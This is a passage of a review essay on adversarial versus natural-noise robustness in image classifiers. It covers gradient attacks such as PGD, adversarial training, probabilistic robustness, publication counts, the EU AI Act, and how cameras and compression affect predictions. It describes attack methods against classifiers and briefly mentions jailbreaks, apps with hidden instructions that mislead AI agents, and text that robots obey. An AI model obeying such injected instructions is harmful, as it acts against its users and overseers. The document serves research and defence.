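# Robustness to natural noise and robustness to adversarial attack: why the first is studied less, and what the two share

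## Two kinds of disturbed input and how robustness to each is measured

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving correct answers when something alters its inputs. Researchers usually call it adversarial robustness when an attacker, or a researcher acting as one, deliberately searches for a small change that makes the model err. They usually call it corruption robustness or natural robustness when the change is unintended, such as one caused by a noisy sensor, a compression step or the weather. Most work on either kind concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label such as "panda".

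A classifier can withstand easily visible random noise and still fail on a much smaller change chosen to mislead it. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested a classifier on a photograph of a panda from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs commonly used for such tests. They first added random noise, much like the grain that a camera sensor produces in poor light. The noise had a standard deviation of 8% of the full brightness range, but the classifier mislabelled only about 0.1% of the noisy copies, as "miniature poodle". They then searched for a change that would cause an error. A search for one particular wrong label found a change about 170 times smaller than the noise. A search that accepted any wrong label found one some 1,300 times smaller, too faint to see, which the classifier labelled "indri",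 a kind of lemur.

### Distance and volume

A classifier f receives a photograph as a list of numbers x, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A picture from CIFAR-10, a popular set of thumbnail images, has 3,072 numbers, and an ImageNet picture at a common working size has about 150,000. The photograph's correct label is y. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length as x that someone or something adds to x.

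Researchers measure the size of a perturbation δ with a norm. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of δ. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The two norms can rank perturbations differently. Shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an l2 norm of about 1.74 and an l-infinity norm of 0.031. Raising one value from 0 to 1 gives 1 under both, so it is the smaller change in l2 but by far the larger one in l-infinity. The distances in the panda example, about 31 for the noise and 0.189 and 0.024 for the two searches, are l2 distances.

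The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest perturbation norm that the tester allows. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified using l-infinity by the precision of digital images. These often store 8 bits per value and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, and a classifier has no good reason to change its answer over differences that small. In general, though, the norm is a proxy for how visible a change is to a person. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces an adversarial example as a picture that looks identical to the original, which nobody can compute directly. The proxy is imperfect, since sliding a detailed picture sideways by one pixel can produce a large norm and no visible difference.

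Ford and colleagues define both kinds of robustness from one object, the error set E, which contains every input that the classifier gets wrong. They assume throughout that a disturbed picture keeps the label of the clean one. Then:

- Adversarial robustness is P[d(x, E) > ε], where x is a random clean picture and d(x, E) is its distance to the nearest error. It is the probability that no error lies within the radius.
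- Corruption robustness is P[x ∉ E], where x is now a random picture from a stated distribution of disturbed images, such as photographs with Gaussian noise. It is the probability that the classifier labels such a picture correctly.

The worst-case measure therefore depends on the distance to the nearest part of the error set, even if that part is very small. The average-case measure depends on the error set's volume, weighted by how likely each disturbance is, regardless of its distance. Volume and distance are related. Ford and colleagues showed that, for Gaussian noise, a given error rate limits how far a typical noisy picture can be from the nearest error. But a classifier can still score very well on volume and very badly on distance, as it did on the panda.

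The average-case measure is also meaningful only for a specified distribution of corruptions, whereas the worst-case measure needs only a norm and a radius. The distribution matters because a classifier can score very differently on blur and fog. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as accuracy averaged over many corruptions, each weighted by roughly how often it occurs in the real world. Because those frequencies are hard to know, the paper's benchmark, ImageNet-C, uses a fixed set of software-generated corruptions instead.

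### Finding the nearest error

Corruption robustness is easy to estimate by sampling disturbed pictures, running the classifier on them and counting the correct answers. Adversarial robustness is hard to measure because, as Ford and colleagues point out, computing the exact distance to the nearest error is an NP-hard problem for each test picture. Researchers search for errors instead, and random guessing works poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the n input values. If every value moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. If every value moves by ε in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel and the expected movement is zero. With weights of similar size, the typical size of the movement grows only with the square root of n, so on a picture of 150,000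 values the coordinated change moves the score several hundred times as far.

The gradient supplies the coordination. A network's loss is a number that rises as its answer gets worse, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture gives, for each value, the direction that raises the loss fastest. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step along the signs of the gradient and called this the fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps:

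1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within the radius around it.
2. Compute the gradient and take a step that raises the loss. Under the l-infinity norm this means adding or subtracting the same small amount α from every value, according to the gradient's sign.
3. If the picture has left the allowed region, move it back to the nearest point inside. Then repeat from step 2 until the budget of steps runs out.

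An error found this way proves that the model is not robust on that picture, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is, since a better search might still succeed. The adversarial robustness that a paper reports is therefore an upper bound. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, had some evidence that the bound was tight. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better.

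That was too optimistic about PGD as people ran it. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many of its failures to the fixed step size and the usual loss function. On one published CIFAR-10 defence, the gradient came out as zero for almost every input value, so PGD had almost nothing to follow. Dividing the network's outputs by a constant restored the gradient without changing any of the network's decisions, and PGD then measured the model's robustness much more accurately. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines two improved versions of PGD with two different attacks and has no settings to tune. They tested it on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases it found lower robustness than the papers had reported.

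### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training picks the network's parameters θ so that the average loss L over the training pictures is small. Mądry and colleagues changed what the average is taken over:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training. Adversarial training alternates between the two. PGD finds high-loss versions of a batch of training pictures, training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those versions, and PGD starts afresh against the adjusted network. If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss close to zero, no perturbation within the radius could fool the network on those pictures. PGD only approximates the maximum, so the procedure doesn't guarantee this. The method set records in 2017, with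 89% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried.

Replacing the inner maximum with an average over random δ gives the formula for noise augmentation, which is training on randomly disturbed copies of the training data. This practice is much older than the concern about attacks. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) traces it to work from 1992.

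### Between the worst case and the average

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and Teh, 2018) proposed estimating what share of the possible disturbances causes an error, which is more informative than checking only whether any of them does. The corresponding measure, now usually called probabilistic robustness, is the probability that f(x + δ) = y, where y is the true label and δ is drawn from a stated distribution around one picture x. Some definitions replace the true label with the classifier's answer on the clean picture, which makes no difference if that answer is correct. When the probability of error is one in many millions, plain sampling would almost never find a failure, so Webb and colleagues used an existing technique for rare events that breaks the estimate into a chain of less rare steps.

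Taken alone, this is still a local average. Robey and colleagues moved it towards the worst case by adding a tolerance ρ and counting a picture as a failure if more than a share ρ of its perturbations cause an error. The panda, with errors in about 0.1% of noisy copies, passes at a tolerance of 1% and fails at 0.01%. A tolerance of zero excludes only errors that random draws have zero probability of hitting, which is very nearly the adversarial standard. In *Robustness between the worst and average case*, Rice, Bair and colleagues instead raise the loss to a power q, average over perturbations, and take the q-th root. The result is the plain average at q = 1 and approaches the maximum loss as q grows.

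For the same radius, adversarial robustness can never exceed probabilistic robustness, since a picture with no nearby errors is also safe from random perturbations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, prove this ordering and then address what seems to be the weakest point of probabilistic robustness, which is that measuring it requires knowing the distribution of perturbations. Most studies assume Gaussian or uniform noise for convenience. Wang and colleagues instead take the lowest score over a family of plausible distributions. If the family has no limits, it includes a distribution that always produces the worst perturbation, and the measure becomes adversarial robustness.

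The better measure depends on whether the disturbance is natural or comes from an attacker. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) links worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to reliability. An engineer who can accept one failure in a million doesn't need a guarantee of zero, and worst-case training tends to reduce accuracy on clean images. Against an attacker, the same failure rate gives little protection, because an attacker can use a gradient search to find the failures instead of sampling inputs at random.

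### Two origins and one word

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They chose a wrong label for a picture and used an optimisation routine to search for the smallest change, in l2 norm, that would make a network return that label. The search succeeded on every picture and network they tried, and many of the altered pictures also fooled networks with other designs or other training data. The paper described the errors as low-probability pockets that random sampling around a picture would hardly ever find, and its results for one small digit classifier support this. Changes found by the search, averaging 0.058 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, caused an error on every training picture. Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the pictures.

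Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, found adversarial examples interesting but thought such carefully chosen noise was unlikely in practice, whereas bad focus and cheap sensors were common. They therefore tested four networks of the time on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, to which they applied blur, noise, low contrast and two kinds of compression. A Persian cat was misclassified as a "toy poodle" when the picture was slightly blurred and as a "chow-chow" when it had mild noise. Under heavy noise, average accuracy fell below 20% on pictures that people still recognised easily, but the networks handled compression well until the quality was very low.

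In the literature, "robustness" without a qualifier usually means adversarial robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) observed that the two terms had become interchangeable, with examples going back to 2016, and attributed this to the popularity of worst-case analysis. Part of the reason may be that adversarial robustness has a clear formal definition. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, call robustness an overloaded term and found clear formal definitions lacking outside the adversarial field, where a norm and a radius define the problem. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) lists adversarial and natural robustness as equal branches, but Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, still wrote that robustness most often equates with the absence of adversarial examples.

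Even researchers who want to stop equating robustness with adversarial robustness still do it. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for probabilistic robustness and states that all existing robustness benchmarks cover only adversarial robustness, although ImageNet-C, which tests natural corruptions, had been public for six years. In speech recognition, "robustness" came to mean robustness to natural noise instead. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that speech researchers have long prioritized street noise, background chatter and wind over adversarial audio, because those disturbances are everywhere and remained unsolved.

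## How uneven the research is, and the reasons for it

### Counting the papers

The review by Drenkow and colleagues offers the most useful comparison of the two bodies of research, because a single search turned up both. They searched Compendex, a large database of engineering publications, for work published between January 2012 and July 2021. Their main query combined any word beginning with "robust" with terms for computer vision and deep learning. A second query left out the vision terms, since papers on general methods often don't mention vision in their abstracts, but covered only the leading conferences and journals. Neither query contained a word for adversarial attacks. The reviewers screened the results by title and abstract, read what remained in full, and kept 53 studies that proposed or tested something against natural noise. Nearly half of the excluded papers dealt only with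 adversarial robustness.

Even the 53 studies cover natural noise unevenly. Thirty-eight are about image classification, while only four are about object detection and two about segmentation, which labels every pixel in an image. Twenty-five look only at sensor effects such as random noise. Nine look at surroundings, mostly lighting and rain, and seven at compression and other processing. The number of studies per year did rise steadily after 2013.

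The counts of papers on adversarial examples are far larger. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who has broken many published defences, kept a public list of such papers. In a reading guide last updated in November 2019, he put the list at more than a thousand papers (Carlini, 2018). The list had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announced that one of the university's research groups would continue it. The continued list added 2,806 papers between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026, or about eight a day.

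Carlini described his list as unfiltered. The Waseda group automated the selection. Every week a program collects new submissions from the preprint server arXiv and weights the words in each paper, favouring those that are common in that paper and rare elsewhere. A statistical model trained on Carlini's list uses these weights to estimate the probability that the paper belongs there, and the page shows every paper at 40% or more. On papers kept out of training, the model ranked one that belonged above one that didn't 99.8% of the time. The low threshold still lets in a good deal of work on related topics. The 226 papers for August 2026 include many on poisoned training data and on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules. One paper, scored at 71%, is about detecting machine-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil.

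The figures 13,697 and 53 come from sources with different criteria, so their ratio of 258 does not measure how much more attention adversarial robustness gets. Drenkow and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed work on images, required a test on altered images, and stopped in 2021. The two lists include preprints on any kind of data, count attacks as well as defences, and run four to five years longer. The lists show how fast the adversarial literature has grown, and the review shows that there was more of it than work on natural noise within one search, but neither gives a reliable ratio.

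### Surprise and an exact definition

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) trace the focus on small changes partly to the surprising errors that Szegedy and colleagues reported. People expect a blurred photograph to be harder to recognise, but if a network gives a different label to a photograph that looks unchanged, it can't be processing the image quite as people do.

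Surprise explains the start of adversarial research better than its later growth. Gilmer and colleagues observe that by 2018 newer papers usually allowed changes large enough to see, and the jailbreaks on the Waseda list don't involve invisible changes to pictures at all. Early tests of natural noise, such as Dodge and Karam's, also found odd errors, but no comparable wave of papers followed.

The exact definition of the adversarial problem probably mattered more. According to the 2018 paper, which Ian Goodfellow co-wrote, he and his colleagues had meant the norm-based version as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. A person normally has to label each new test picture, but under this definition a picture within a small radius of a labelled one can be given the same label. Researchers can therefore generate as many labelled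 test pictures as they need and compare their results with everyone else's.

Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers that followed what they call the standard rules. Under these rules, the attacker receives a random picture from the data, may change it by up to ε in some norm, and wins if the model errs. They take the number of papers as a sign that rules with a measurable outcome make follow-up research easier. That seems right, although the effect of the rules is hard to separate from the other things that made the topic popular.

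Research on natural noise had no such rules. Most of the 53 studies that Drenkow and colleagues reviewed assumed only that a model's performance shouldn't drop when its input gets worse, without specifying which conditions count, how severe they can be, or how much their likelihood matters. Two widely used metrics weight all corruptions equally, though snow is common in some places and very rare in Egypt or Florida. The classification studies also differed in their metrics. Ordinary accuracy was reported in 28, seven used the error score that comes with ImageNet-C, and two used the ratio of accuracy on corrupted pictures to accuracy on clean ones.

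Drenkow and colleagues offer a framework that models how an image is produced. A sensor captures a scene of objects and their surroundings, and processing may alter the result. They treat natural noise as a rare outcome of this process, such as extreme weather in a place where the weather is usually mild. Moving the camera to another country is different because it changes which conditions are normal. To test a model, a researcher would make one rare condition common, leave the rest of the process alone, and measure the model's accuracy. The framework is clearer than most earlier work, but a full definition needs the probability of each condition, and in most situations nobody knows the true probabilities.

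The adversarial definition of robustness, which limits the norm of the change to an image, doesn't help either. Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered values fully dark or fully bright. Suppose it hits 1% of the 150,000 values in an ImageNet picture and moves each by half the brightness range. The l2 norm of the change is then about 19, roughly a hundred times the distance at which an attack aiming for one chosen wrong label fooled the panda classifier. Common corruptions often exceed norm limits, and Drenkow and colleagues conclude that such limits frequently don't translate to real conditions.

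There are two reasons not to overstate the importance of the definition. First, a field can have a leaderboard without an exact definition, since ImageNet-C offers a fixed set of pictures and a score. Second, the exactly defined problem turned out to be a poor substitute for other problems. Gilmer and colleagues write that the best solutions essentially optimise the metric directly and seem not to generalise to other kinds of attack, contrary to what Goodfellow and colleagues had hoped.

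### A contest that keeps producing papers

Adversarial research keeps producing new papers because one group proposes a defence, another breaks it, and someone then proposes a repair. According to Gilmer and colleagues, three papers by Carlini and his co-authors had shown by 2018 that 18 defences were less robust than first reported. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), Carlini announced that he and three colleagues had broken thirteen more in two months. The resulting paper, *On Adaptive Attacks* (2020), reports that twelve of the thirteen teams acknowledged that the attacks worked and that the other hadn't replied. ML Anthology's index of his publications, *Carlini, Nicholas*, lists a 2025 conference paper that provides a benchmark for how well automated systems can break published defences.

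A reported robustness figure is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. Gilmer and colleagues therefore look for a warning sign they call hardness inversion, in which a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. The defence can't really be more robust to the stronger attacker, who could always copy the weaker one. An inversion might occur, for example, when an attacker with full access to the model follows its gradient and gets stuck, while an attacker without that access succeeds by another method. Inversions appeared in a number of published papers.

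Gilmer and colleagues point out that it matters a great deal whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If an attacker settles on a procedure without regard to the defender's model, the procedure produces a fixed distribution of inputs, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. An attacker who moves second can look for whatever the training missed. Fog and sensor noise are like an attacker who moves first, because they don't depend on the model. Later papers can therefore improve on a good corruption benchmark score, but they can seldom invalidate it.

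Research on natural noise may be less rigorous because it has no opponent. In 18 of the studies that Drenkow and colleagues reviewed, the training data included corruptions, and in ten of those the test corruptions appeared to come from the same distribution. The reviewers doubt that this fairly tests how a model copes with rare conditions. In adversarial research, someone would probably have tested the models on a different corruption and published the result.

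The contest between attacks and defences helps explain why there are so many adversarial papers, but it is also a reason to discount their number. Some of the 13,697 entries record progress, while others are defences that were later broken and the papers that broke them.

### Whether the attackers are realistic

Many papers on defences say they are about security. Gilmer and colleagues quote one that calls small perturbations a "major security concern in real-world applications". They found that such papers only occasionally mentioned real cases and almost never discussed them at length. They also knew of no applied work that had used the standard rules to secure a real system. The first observations of the problem had no security motive, and the security argument came later.

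To check whether the argument holds, they sorted attackers by what each one is free to submit:

- **Indistinguishable change.** The attacker starts from a given input and may alter it only in ways that nobody can detect.
- **Content-preserving change.** The attacker starts from a given input and may alter it visibly as long as the content survives. People who stream a pay-per-view boxing match illegally can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, and their viewers don't mind.
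- **Non-suspicious input.** The attacker may submit anything that seems genuine. Someone banned from a building might wear a disguise that fools both the cameras and the guards.
- **Content-constrained input.** The attacker may submit anything that carries a certain payload. Spam has to deliver its advertisement, and malware has to run.
- **Unconstrained input.** The attacker may submit anything at all, for instance to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

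Gilmer and colleagues found plausible cases for every kind of attacker except the one who best matches the standard rules, who must make an indistinguishable change. An attacker may well prefer a subtle change, but one who can't manage it will usually do something cruder.

Papers on defences often use the example of a stop sign altered slightly so that self-driving cars ignore it. Someone who wants to cause a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. The makers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows signs over. Altering a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it is hardly a more convincing example. A human reviews the ticket if the driver contests it, and a spray that overexposes the photograph would be simpler and would also stop a human from reading the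 plate.

The standard rules can also give a false sense of safety. In 2018 the strongest defence on the MNIST digits was by Mądry and colleagues, and nobody had broken it within its radius of 0.3 in l-infinity norm. Gilmer and colleagues attacked it by changing only background pixels that were not close to the digit's strokes. The digits remained easy to read, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Another attack drew a straight line across the image at a random angle. It used no information about the model's design, parameters or training data, and typically found an error within six tries.

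An attacker may not need to alter anything, because submitting ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong will eventually work. Many defences make the model get more ordinary pictures wrong. In a comparison by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, which Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, one defence was worth the loss in clean accuracy only if attackers who followed the assumed rules were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another defence was never the best choice, however common attackers were.

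Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on part of this in the paper. He argued that for security, the number of errors matters less than whether attackers can easily find them, repeat them and reuse them on other models. The inputs that the fast gradient sign method produces take up no volume, yet most undefended models misclassify them, and an attacker knows exactly how to find them. He also considered small perturbations a useful subject for basic research. Both points seem fair and are good reasons to study the problem, but the research still lacks an example of a real-world attacker.

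Security is a more convincing motive now than in 2018, though mostly for attacks that don't depend on keeping a change within a small norm. The August 2026 entries on the Waseda list include work on two such attacks: instructions hidden in phone apps to mislead the AI agents that operate them, and text on a sheet of paper that robots obey. Taking security seriously can also include studying natural noise, since Gilmer and colleagues call reducing errors on noisy pictures a necessary step towards stopping attackers who are free to change a picture visibly.

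### The expectation that more data will be enough

Natural noise may also attract less research because the problem seems likely to go away as training sets grow. This view had some support by 2021. Drenkow and colleagues cite work by Robert Geirhos and others that found larger training sets were the most successful way to make networks more robust. But they also complain of a growing over-reliance on data, and a gap remained even with hundreds of millions of images. Models trained on web-scale data have since come close to saturating some of the standard corruption benchmarks, so the expectation looks better founded now.

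Natural noise can also look like the milder problem because, in the review's results, most types of corruption reduce accuracy less than adversarial examples do. The review's abstract, however, calls the two effects similar in magnitude. In eleven of the studies that tested several types of corruption, noise still cut accuracy by more than 20% after the researchers had applied their own remedy, and in six of those by more than 30%. No method performed nearly as well on every type and severity of corruption as it did on clean pictures.

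Drenkow and colleagues doubted that data alone could close the gap, because rare conditions come in too many combinations for any training set to cover. Snow, glare, a dirty lens and heavy compression can affect an image in any mixture. They also noted that training on a narrow set of corruptions tends to produce robustness only to similar ones.

This expectation has the least direct support of all the reasons for the imbalance, so it is hard to say how far it kept researchers away. Faith in data seems to have influenced those who worked on natural noise. Of the 31 studies that set out to improve robustness and also tested it, 13 changed the training data, ten the network's design and eight the training objective. But that isn't evidence that anyone avoided natural noise because they expected the problem to go away on its own.

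### Natural noise under other names

In speech recognition, unlike in work on images, researchers put everyday noise first, as Hendrycks and Dietterich observed. Yet the technical reasons that favoured adversarial research on images also applied to speech, since there were surprising errors to study and a small change to measure. Gilmer and colleagues describe two attacks on speech systems. One uses sounds that people can't understand but that devices obey as commands. The other adds a small disturbance to a clean recording, which changes what the system transcribes while leaving the audio 99% similar.

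The difference may be that a dictation program has to work on a noisy street from the day it goes on sale, whereas image classifiers were tested for years on clean photographs from the web. If so, research priorities depend a good deal on what goes wrong in ordinary use. But speech recognition is only one field, and this description of it comes from researchers who work mainly on images.

In vision, too, there is more research on natural noise than a search for "robustness" suggests. Drenkow and colleagues excluded studies of denoising, sharpening and other kinds of image restoration, as well as work on audio and text. Their main search also required a word beginning with "robust", which a paper about a better camera sensor may not contain. Other relevant work is labelled domain generalisation (training a model to work on kinds of data it hasn't seen) or data augmentation. Drenkow and colleagues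 note that researchers often confuse robustness to corruptions with domain generalisation, and one of the 53 studies they reviewed treats the two as loosely the same problem.

The 53 studies are scattered across different subjects. Twelve proposed a general-purpose method and tested it on corrupted images, but robustness was not their main aim. Others were about white balance, blood-cell images, motion estimation in rain, or tracking a vehicle's movement from its camera. A researcher in one of these areas might never come across work in the others, or might not think of it as part of the same field.

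Adversarial papers are much easier to find than papers on natural noise, because they share a term and usually cite the same few early works. The true imbalance is therefore probably smaller than the gap in paper counts. Good evidence shows that natural noise gets less attention under the heading of robustness, but how much less work there is on it overall is unknown.

### How the EU AI Act divides the problem

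The EU's AI Act covers the two kinds of disturbance in separate paragraphs of Article 15, which sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those in medical devices or in hiring. Paragraph 4, in the text of the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Backup and fail-safe plans are among the ways to achieve this. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It names adversarial examples, poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality.

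*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) matches paragraph 4 with what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, and paragraph 5 with adversarial robustness. In the Act, "robustness" therefore refers mainly to natural noise and other unintended problems, which is nearly the reverse of its usual meaning in computer vision. For example, if a hospital replaces its X-ray machine and a classifier begins to misread the slightly different images, the problem falls under paragraph 4. Paragraph 5 applies if an intruder alters the images to cause the same mistakes.

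The EU's AI Act assigns problems with unintended causes to robustness and those with deliberate causes to cybersecurity, a split that Nolte and colleagues consider artificial. The EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act covers threats whether or not anyone intended them. Ethics guidelines from 2019 and a white paper from 2020, on which the AI Act builds, both counted resistance to attack as part of robustness. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act was the first official document to move it to cybersecurity. One of the AI Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but aren't strictly binding, still describes resistance to attempts to alter a system as part of technical robustness.

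The Act doesn't define robustness, so it leaves open many of the same questions as the research on natural noise. Paragraph 4 doesn't specify which conditions a system must withstand or how often it may fail. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, and technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. Nolte and colleagues also quote the Commission's impact assessment, according to which businesses would have to make sure their products work anyway, but substandard operators still needed the rule. Such routine checks might also explain some of the missing research, since a company that tests its cameras in the rain as part of quality control has little reason to write a paper about it.

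A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems embedded in regulated products.

The amendment also makes the difference between the two paragraphs clearer. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds a rule for systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements. Systems that meet certain conditions of that law count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule in substance, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex. The rule doesn't extend to the robustness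 requirement, so a manufacturer that relies on it must still show separately that its system copes with errors and faults under paragraph 4.

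## How cameras, compression and weather change a prediction

Light crosses the air, and a camera's lens focuses it on a sensor. Software turns the sensor's readings into a picture, and other software compresses, stores, decodes and resizes the picture before a classifier receives it. Each step can change the numbers that reach the classifier, sometimes in ways a person wouldn't notice.

### From the scene to the model

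Drenkow and colleagues set out their framework as a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. It starts with the task, such as recognising street signs, because the task determines what in a scene matters and what is background. The environment, E, is the background, including the weather, the light and any objects that block the view. The sensor, S, records the scene, and rendering, R, turns the recording into the final image, X. The image and the task determine the correct label. Each variable also has its own source of randomness, so one street can produce many different images.

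The diagram doesn't include the classifier, so natural noise can't depend on it. An attacker adds a connection from the classifier to X or E, because the classifier influences which change the attacker chooses. Editing pixels to fool a particular classifier changes X directly, and putting a misleading patch on a street sign changes E.

Weather and light affect the picture first. Fog scatters light on its way to the camera, so an object's contrast falls roughly exponentially with distance. A car far ahead can vanish while a nearby one stays clear. Glare floods part of the picture with light, and snow or dust hides part of the scene.

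An out-of-focus lens spreads the light from each point over several pixels, and a camera that moves during the exposure smears it along a line. Even a perfect sensor would record shot noise, because light arrives as separate photons at random moments. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count has a standard deviation of √N, which is 1/√N of the signal. That is 1% for 10,000 photons but 10% for 100, so pictures taken in poor light look grainy.

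A phone then passes the readings to its image signal processor, or ISP. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2020) lists colour correction, lens correction, noise reduction and demosaicing as typical stages. Most sensors measure only one colour at each pixel, and demosaicing estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. Manufacturers make different choices at every stage, and phones of the same model can reportedly contain different ISPs. No ISP adjusts its processing to suit the classifier that will later label the picture, although some adjust it to suit the object shown.

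JPEG compression makes a file smaller by dividing the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describing each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounding the amount of each pattern. It rounds the fine patterns most heavily because people notice them least, and this choice does not take neural networks into account.

Before a classifier can use an image file, software has to decode it and resize the picture. One resizing method copies the nearest pixel, while others average several. In *Robust ART*, a comparison of more than a thousand network designs, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) call such differences system noise and describe it as frequent, independent of the model and imperceptible to people. Invisible changes can therefore affect a prediction even when no one is attacking the model.

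The effect of natural noise depends on the model, even though the model plays no part in causing it. The same blur can make one network err and leave another's answer unchanged.

Drenkow and colleagues count a weather condition e as natural noise if its probability, p(E = e), is below a small threshold δ, and they apply the same rule to the sensor and the rendering step. Models fail under such conditions because they are rare. Training usually minimises average error, so a condition that affects few pictures has little influence on the trained model, and a limited training set may not include it at all.

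This definition works well for blizzards but badly for phones, because an iPhone's colour processing is not a rare event. Nearly every picture on the web has been compressed, and Tang and colleagues list frequent occurrence among the characteristics of natural noise. A condition can be common in use and still be rare in the training data. But if the process behind the training data never produced the condition, the definition doesn't cover it.

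### One picture, five phones

Cidon and colleagues measured how much a classifier's predictions depend on which phone takes the picture. They collected 1,537 pictures of water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks, and displayed them on a monitor in a room with light-blocking curtains. Five phones on a mount photographed the screen: a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR, and models from LG, HTC and Motorola. With shots from five angles, this produced 68,125 photographs. The same copy of MobileNetV2, a small network suited to phones and trained on ImageNet, classified them all. The researchers checked the answers by hand and accepted "red wine", for example, for a bottle of red wine.

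The network's accuracy was similar on all five phones, between 59% and 64%, but two phones can have the same accuracy with errors on different pictures. Cidon and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called instability, the share of pictures for which the network was right with at least one phone and wrong with at least one other. Instability was 14–17%. A picture counted as stable if the network was wrong with every phone, even if the wrong answers differed.

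Some instability occurs even with a single phone. A Galaxy S10 that nobody touched took two photographs of a water bottle one second apart, and the network classified one as "bubble" and the other as "water bottle". Instability was much lower within one phone model than between different phone models. For most of the unstable pictures, the network had low confidence in its answers, right or wrong, so a little noise was enough to change the result. For a noticeable minority, it had high confidence with one phone and low confidence with another.

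To find the causes, the researchers varied one step at a time. They started with raw photographs from the iPhone and the Samsung, without the phones' usual processing and compression. When these were saved as JPEGs at three quality settings, accuracy ranged from 54.0% to 54.5% and was highest at the lowest quality, but instability was 7.6%. Across four file formats (JPEG, PNG, WebP and HEIF), instability was 9.66%.

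Image processing was harder to isolate because no phone gave full access to its image signal processor. Cidon and colleagues instead converted the same raw photographs with two desktop programs, Adobe Photoshop and ImageMagick. Accuracy was 49.96% with Photoshop and 54.75% with ImageMagick, and instability was 14.11%. It follows that the network was right only on the ImageMagick version for about 9.45% of the photographs and only on the Photoshop version for about 4.66%. Accuracy differed by only 4.79 points because most of these changes cancel out.

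The processor and operating system made almost no difference. In this test, five other phones ran the network on identical stored pictures, so their cameras played no part. Instability was 0.64%, all of it from a Huawei and a Xiaomi phone that agreed with each other but not with the other three. These two had decoded the JPEG files into slightly different pixels, and the instability disappeared when the researchers used PNG files instead.

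The figures for compression (about 5–10%) and image processing (about 14%) can't be added together, because a picture that is hard for the network to classify may change its label under either alteration and be counted in both. Comparing more versions of a picture also gives its label more chances to change. The figure for processing also depends on how well two desktop programs imitate the differences between phones.

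### Three ways to make phones agree

The main remedy that Cidon and colleagues tried was stability training, an existing method that they adapted to phones. For each training picture x, it uses an altered version x′ and minimises

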